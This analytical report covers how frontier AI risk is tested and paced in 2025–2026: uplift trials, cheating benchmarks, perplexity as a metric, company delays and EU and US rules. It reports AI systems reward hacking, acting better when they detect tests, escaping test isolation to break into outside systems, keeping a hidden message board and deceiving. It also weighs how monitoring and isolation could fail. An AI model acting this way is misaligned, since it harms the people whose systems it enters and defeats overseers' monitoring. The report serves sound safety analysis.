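Two controlled studies published in early 2026 had very different results on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

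Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices in a real laboratory to carry out harmless versions of the steps for building a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of the group with only the internet. That is four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. Pooling the steps, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the novices' chances, to 2.6.

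The most likely explanation for the contrast is that handling cells and liquids takes practice that a chatbot cannot supply. A government that relied on the computer-based tests would have thought the models much more dangerous than the laboratory trial suggests. But the trial's results came out months later, when companies had already released better models. Such trials are the best available check on whether a quick test predicts harm, but they are too slow to repeat for every new model.

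Trials that compare people working with and without AI may become harder to run. METR measured how much AI speeds up software developers by randomly allowing or forbidding its use on each task. Its Progress Report says the method is no longer reliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. The remaining tasks made AI look less useful than it was. Studies of dangerous tasks could have the same problem if few people are willing to work for weeks without AI.

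The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. METR likewise finds that models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR is considering more realistic simulations, but does not know whether it can make them realistic enough.

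A model can also behave differently in use than in tests because its surroundings differ. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated if they saw that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the others. A company that tested one agent at a time would have badly underestimated how often agents cheat in a team.

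### Cheating rates with no pass mark

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of frontier models. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking that measures how often each of 20 models cheats across 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

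| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This is a real advance on the company reports of 2025. One organisation tested all the models on the same scenarios, kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and published the results. Ordinary measurement error is also unlikely to explain gaps this large.

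Gray Swan says only that lower is better. An agent that cheated on 0.8 percent of 1,000 daily tasks would cheat eight times a day. That might be tolerable if it skipped a formatting check, but not if it deleted other people's files. Justifying a threshold requires knowing how much damage each kind of cheating does and how often it happens in ordinary work compared with these scenarios. Researchers have a usable measure here, and most of the remaining work is deciding how much risk to accept.

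The tracker's figures for biological weapons show how the choice of unit affects that decision. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and reports 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice and block someone who keeps trying, so a threshold for the single-attempt figure would have to account for how well the company monitors its users.

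### Perplexity as a shared scale

OpenAI has proposed a measure that all frontier developers could use to pace their progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity should inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

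log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 50 percent, the log-perplexity is 0.69. If p is always 80 percent, it falls to 0.22. Lower scores mean better prediction.

Companies first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and most later techniques draw on the intelligence this produces. Pachocki therefore argues that perplexity should track the underlying source of progress. It also avoids some of the trouble with benchmarks, because nobody has to invent harder tasks or pay experts to attempt them. Some METR staff welcomed the idea, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. One of them, writing in a personal capacity, thought it better than a limit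 on computing power, since companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computers.

However, perplexity measures capability, not safety. O’Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity doesn't show what an agent will do once it has access to other software. Two models with the same score could differ widely in how often they cheat or how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. At most, perplexity could mark a capability threshold above which a developer has to provide other evidence of safety.

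Perplexity is an incomplete measure even of capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model could do far more. The improvement came from training after the prediction stage. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much improvement perplexity misses in models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap did not cover.

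Comparing companies would also take some work. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score, though a tester could correct for much of this by averaging over characters instead. Choosing the text is harder. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Rivals cannot use that code while it is secret, and they could train on it if OpenAI published it. An independent organisation could test every company's models on a secret collection of text, but it would need access to the models before release.

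*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. People often monitor a model by reading that reasoning, so models with lower perplexity may be harder to supervise. This is a safety reason to track perplexity, but it doesn't establish a value at which to stop.

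OpenAI has not proposed a value either. After Pachocki's article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They said the first level should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where it should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Anthropic has since published its own perplexity scores and the disadvantages it sees in using them to set the pace.

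Publishing the scores could also affect the race between companies. Pachocki acknowledges that the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing where rivals stand makes closely matched competitors take more risks, unless a common limit applies to all of them.

### Too little time and access

Outside testers often have too little time to run even the existing tests. METR says a time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious results. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies were giving them only days with a model before release, down from weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they can reach before finishing a thorough evaluation.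 METR does not promise to cover every model, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

A shortage of money also limits testing. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. Large AI companies can afford such sums far more easily than the organisations that check them.

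Companies also give testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios. A tester might therefore hesitate to publish a damaging result, and outsiders might doubt a favourable one even if the tester had been honest. Better safety metrics would not solve this problem, because it comes from the lack of a checker whom everyone trusts.

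In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holz makes the same complaint about the most serious findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

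Those incidents happened during testing, before any public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable, badly behaved model could do harm while its developer is still training or evaluating it, so outside testing should begin during training. Testers would then need access to unfinished models for months, whereas some currently get a few days with a finished one.

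## When AI companies released models and when they held them back, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have released most frontier models without an agreed way to show they were safe, and the lack of one rarely stopped a release by itself. In 2026 companies began to hold models back more often, usually after a bad result on their own tests or an incident during testing. Most delays of known length lasted weeks.

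The table lists the best-documented decisions, with the cause that each company gave.

| Date | Model or work | What the company held back | For how long | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic's first Claude | General release | About a year | Wish not to speed up AI progress |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | General release | About 7 months | Testing and safety work |
| June 2024 | ChatGPT's voice mode | Limited release | About a month | Content safeguards and computing capacity not ready |
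| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Release to cheaper subscriptions | About a week | Lack of computing power |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Nothing | No announced delay | Threshold in doubt, so stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | General release | About 3 weeks | Unfinished tests |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Open-ended | Hacking ability |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's newest models | Part of training | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Incident, and a threshold in doubt |
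| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Some internal work, and release | Released about 4 weeks later | Threshold in doubt |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's most advanced models | Training | Until it had more safeguards | Incidents |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | Never released | Failed tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Higher standard for security and alignment |
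| By November 2026 | Some Anthropic frontier models | General release | Until misuse classifiers improve | Safeguards below its standard |
| By November 2026 | An Anthropic frontier model | Full internal use | Not stated | Testing and monitoring unfinished |

The stated reason for a delay can be incomplete. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing it and improving its behaviour, but much of that work also made it a better product. The table may also be missing some shelved models, because companies don't have to announce them.

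### Company policies and capability thresholds

Most leading developers have promised in their policies to strengthen safeguards when their models reach specified levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

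OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

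These thresholds describe abilities in words, so someone has to decide which test results meet them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model doubles novices' scores on written biology problems but makes no clear difference in a laboratory, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it meets that threshold. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because understanding of these risks is still developing. METR notes that the policies of xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks.

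A company with such a policy has accepted a private form of prior approval, which it can loosen by rewriting the policy.

### Releasing a model when a threshold is in doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons. In one of its trials, experts graded plans that people had written for acquiring such weapons. People using Claude Opus 4 scored about 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon. Anthropic said it had ruled out crossing the threshold for every earlier model but could not do so for this one.

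Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards its policy required above the threshold. These included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The missing metric made the release more expensive and somewhat more restrictive, but customers still got the model, and Anthropic announced no delay.

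OpenAI faced a similar doubt in February 2026 but decided the other way when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore a new California law. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had rated the model High for cybersecurity, but argued that its policy required the additional safeguards in question only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect measures.

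Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model has crossed a danger threshold, and no test can settle whether it has. The model gets safeguards if the company's policy requires them unless the danger can be ruled out, but it is released without them if the policy requires them only once the danger has been found. Here too, the effect of the missing metric depends on where the burden of proof lies, in this case under the company's own policy.

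Doubt did delay one release in 2025. OpenAI had planned to publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, in mid-July. A few days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version did not reach the High level, and the company released the original model on August 5. The delay fits Gans's result that irreversible releases call for more caution. It was short because OpenAI already knew which test it wanted and could run it in a few weeks.

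### Shorter tests and a weaker promise

Meanwhile, competition was reducing the time available for ordinary tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation may have sped up those tests, but they are designed to detect dangers that people have already thought of.

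The same month, OpenAI revised its policy so that it could adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic added that a pause by careful developers could leave the least careful ones to set the pace of AI development.

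One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but they could not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but an ambiguous result is unlikely to persuade many of them.

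Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change suggested methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without anyone noticing. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's argument about rivals would apply even with perfect tests, so the missing metric was only part of the reason. But without that metric, the old promise to stop at a set threshold was harder to keep, because the company couldn't easily tell when it had reached the threshold.

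### Incidents during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI companies first responded to models' stronger hacking abilities by limiting who could use the models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies. It was the first AI company to launch a new model this way, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI likewise restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes. Both companies were giving defenders a head start, so some customers got the models on time, while the public got them much later or never.

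Limits on customers could not prevent incidents during a company's own testing. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced to reveal the models' full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models also reached four other outside services, Fortune (2026) reports.

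Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

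The break-in also led OpenAI to discover that models in training had for months shared what amounted to a message board, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The company's ordinary checks had missed it. An incident can provide safety evidence that no evaluation was designed to collect, but it does so by causing some of the harm.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restarted the work piece by piece under tighter controls. On August 7, it also announced that, given new test results, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security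 rules.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The largest planned run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI gave both the incident and the doubt about Astra as reasons.

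Altman wrote that OpenAI expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress", as SmarterX quotes him. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after saying it could not rule out that the model reached the Critical level, the most serious in its policy. The Next Web (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. It was the company's first model to do so, and OpenAI released it with extra monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, according to Android Authority. Reaching that level therefore delayed the model and added safeguards,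 as the policy intended, but did not keep it from the public.

For the launch, OpenAI had based a new test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they overstepped their limits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases when it ran without safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But, as with Utah's first 100 patients, a clean record in a limited test does not rule out rarer failures, and a developer can train a model to avoid a known failure without making it more careful in general.

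### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models in the week before September 28 and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

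On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the decision to failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty.

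OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 and compared it with GPT-6 Astra from September. If GPT-6.1 had launched in October as planned, customers would have had an upgrade 17 to 47 days sooner. That is a reasonable estimate of the delay to the public, although GPT-6.2 might have come out in November anyway.

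The successor later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. The extra weeks may have helped, but GPT-6.1 has no comparable public score, so outsiders can't tell how much changed. Jain spoke of "an extremely high bar" but gave no number, so outsiders also don't know how far the cancelled model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to a private company making it. The same staff could have decided to release the model, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known what the tests had found.

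### Safety cases before training

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Britain and the UN want from makers of driverless cars.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill many people, and that they usually concern deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The summer's incidents gave that argument some support, because the models caused damage before anyone had decided whether to release them.

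OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. To support a claim that a model will not break into outside systems during a training run, a developer might argue that isolation will keep the model off the internet, that monitoring will detect an attempt to get out, and that staff can stop the run in time.

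A reviewer might question the response times in OpenAI's August description of its monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An attack could therefore continue for about an hour, and the argument depends on the isolation lasting that long.

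The combined effect of safeguards is also harder to estimate than it looks. If isolation stops 99 percent of attempts and monitors catch 95 percent in time, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, but only if the two safeguards fail independently. A model that can get through isolation may also be better at hiding from the monitors, in which case the real figure could be much closer to one in 100.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how metal fails, while AI developers have to make a safety case for a model that does not exist yet, based partly on the behaviour of smaller ones.

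A safety case does not depend on a single agreed measure, because the developer can combine many kinds of evidence. Someone still has to set the threshold for acceptable risk, such as whether one successful attempt in 2,000 is tolerable. At OpenAI, the company itself would decide this unless an outsider has the power to reject its safety case. OpenAI says it had also introduced a mandatory alignment test before it used Astra more widely inside the company. Together with a safety case for training, this would put a checkpoint before each step, from training to internal use to public release.

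### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay on November 30, and some press accounts treated them as one. First, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted it.

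Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining. For releases, Amodei gave a condition but no date. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about releases but describes a six-week delay to the public launch of the latest model.

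A company starts pretraining months before it has a product, so a delay in January affects models that the public would not have seen until later in 2027. The company may also make up some of the lost time. The pause for better classifiers, by contrast, held up models that were otherwise nearly ready for release.

Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait limits internal deployment, which the public would not otherwise notice. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. This should ease the shortage of time and access that outside testers complained about in July.

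Some employees wanted their companies to do much more. By August, over 1,300 people at AI companies had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to SmarterX. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These internal models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

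Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the summer's incidents support that view. If the companies kept their best models to themselves, the public would see a long delay while the companies continued to deploy the models internally, where fewer outsiders could notice a problem.

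### What it costs to wait alone

Both companies argue that caution puts them at a disadvantage unless their rivals are cautious too. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar case for shared rules, arguing that each developer could stop to work on safety if it knew its rivals had to meet the same requirements.

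METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a delay matters. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that falls six weeks behind has models with a time horizon about 23 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. Customers might well notice the difference, although they also care about price and reliability. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 percent as much as running the monitored models, and the company could have used that power for research or sold it.

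The order of events also fits the argument. Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August, but by the end of November it had delayed both training and releases. In between, OpenAI paused training again and cancelled a model, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, makes roughly this point and adds that Chinese developers also seemed to be falling behind. But Anthropic may instead have learned something new about its own models, and one sequence of events is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

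Critics doubt that the companies gave up as much by pausing as they suggest. One commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, the six-week pause would be a normal gap between projects. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could check more directly if Anthropic let them compare its original training schedule with how it used its computers.

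Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection that Anthropic hopes to set an example for other companies but encourages them to race by staying at the front. Mowshowitz considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". On this view, a six-week delay does little if the company then continues towards the same goal. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has long been building a story about safety that strengthens its market position.

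A delay can serve a company's interests and still reduce risk. GPT-6.1 Astra might have embarrassed OpenAI if it had deceived paying customers, so cancelling it may have been good business. Self-interest matters more for predicting later decisions, because a company with a commercial reason to pause one release may not pause another if doing so would lose it money.

Shared rules would need something to measure, and most of the proposed limits are only proxies for risk, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges. It would prefer a direct limit enforced by independent assessors, such as less than a 1 percent existential risk per month for a company. A company that stayed just under that limit all year would accumulate a risk of about 11 percent. Many people would find that far too high, and no current evaluation could distinguish 1 percent a month from 0.1 percent.

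### Incidents or missing metrics

Incidents led to both of OpenAI's training pauses. The first restrictions came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before the company had its worrying results for Astra, and the September pause followed the reports of agents exceeding their instructions. Nobody needed an agreed metric to recognise these as failures, since a model that breaks into another company's systems has failed by almost any standard. The incidents gave cautious people in the company evidence they could use, as an agreed test would have done.

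GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's classifiers are different because in each case the company had a test and did not like the result. An agreed metric would probably have stopped the model too, so the lack of one did not cause the delay. This roughly matches the worked example of a firm that is free to release, where a test slows deployment if a fail makes the firm expect a loss.

The same reasoning suggests that other models came out sooner because there were no agreed metrics. Developers had released Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. Almost any agreed limit on cheating would have delayed these models until their developers fixed them, though that might have taken only a few weeks.

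Missing evidence caused delays mainly where a company had put the burden of proof on itself. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model by about three weeks for a test, and GPT-6 Astra by about four while it worked on safeguards for a danger it could not rule out. Its largest training run stopped partly because of an incident, and was still on hold in mid-August because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment. With an accepted test of alignment, the company could have restarted the run sooner or had a clear reason to abandon it.

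## What governments did while testing standards were missing

In 2026 the European Union and the United States responded in opposite ways to AI systems that nobody had an agreed way to test. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late, and the products stayed on sale. US officials, who had no such rules, forced one developer to withdraw two models for up to 19 days and asked another to hold a model back from the public, a delay that lasted 13 days. They published no threshold in either case.

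### Late standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or school admissions, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for that level. Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the detail.

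The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The duties for sensitive uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the main standards were finished.

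In November 2025, the Commission proposed a postponement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It cited the lack of harmonised standards, missing guidance, and member states' slowness in appointing authorities and certifiers. Under the proposal, the duties for sensitive uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed, and no later than December 2, 2027. The duties for regulated products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2, 2028. The provision for an earlier start is good evidence that the late standards were a real reason for the delay, because a government that only wanted more time would not have needed it.

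The final law dropped the trigger and kept the two dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. The duties will now start in December 2027, regardless of when the standards are finished.

Late standards were only part of the reason for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, complaining that EU digital rules were unclear and overlapping, and the Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to cut costs. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies were late. The missing standards probably made a delay easy to justify, and pressure from industry made it more attractive than the alternatives.

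A company that sells software for screening job applicants can therefore keep selling it for another 16 months without showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. This exemption resembles the US chemicals law of 1976, which let existing chemicals stay on sale without testing, although software changes more often than chemicals do.

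If lawmakers had kept the original date, the lack of standards might have slowed deployment. Makers would have had to interpret "appropriate" accuracy at their own risk. Without harmonised standards to rely on, makers of some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, cannot assess their own products and have to use an outside certifier. Lawmakers avoided that delay by postponing the duties, and accepted the risk of leaving the products on sale.

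For general-purpose models, the EU instead let developers' duties begin on August 2, 2025, as planned, although no harmonised standards existed for them either. Developers could rely on a code of practice that independent experts had drafted. It was published about ten weeks late, but 23 days before the duties began.

The code asks each developer of the most capable models to define its own levels of severe risk, decide which risks are acceptable, and explain the decision to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The experts finished the code in time partly because they did not have to agree on a common threshold. Two developers can therefore follow the code while accepting different amounts of risk, much as makers of driverless cars can under Britain's proposed guidance.

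### Two Anthropic models withdrawn in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on testing frontier models for hacking ability. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

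The order sets up a capability threshold, which identifies the models the government wants to examine. It does not provide for an acceptance threshold, so the developer of a covered model would still not know what result counts as safe enough for release. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

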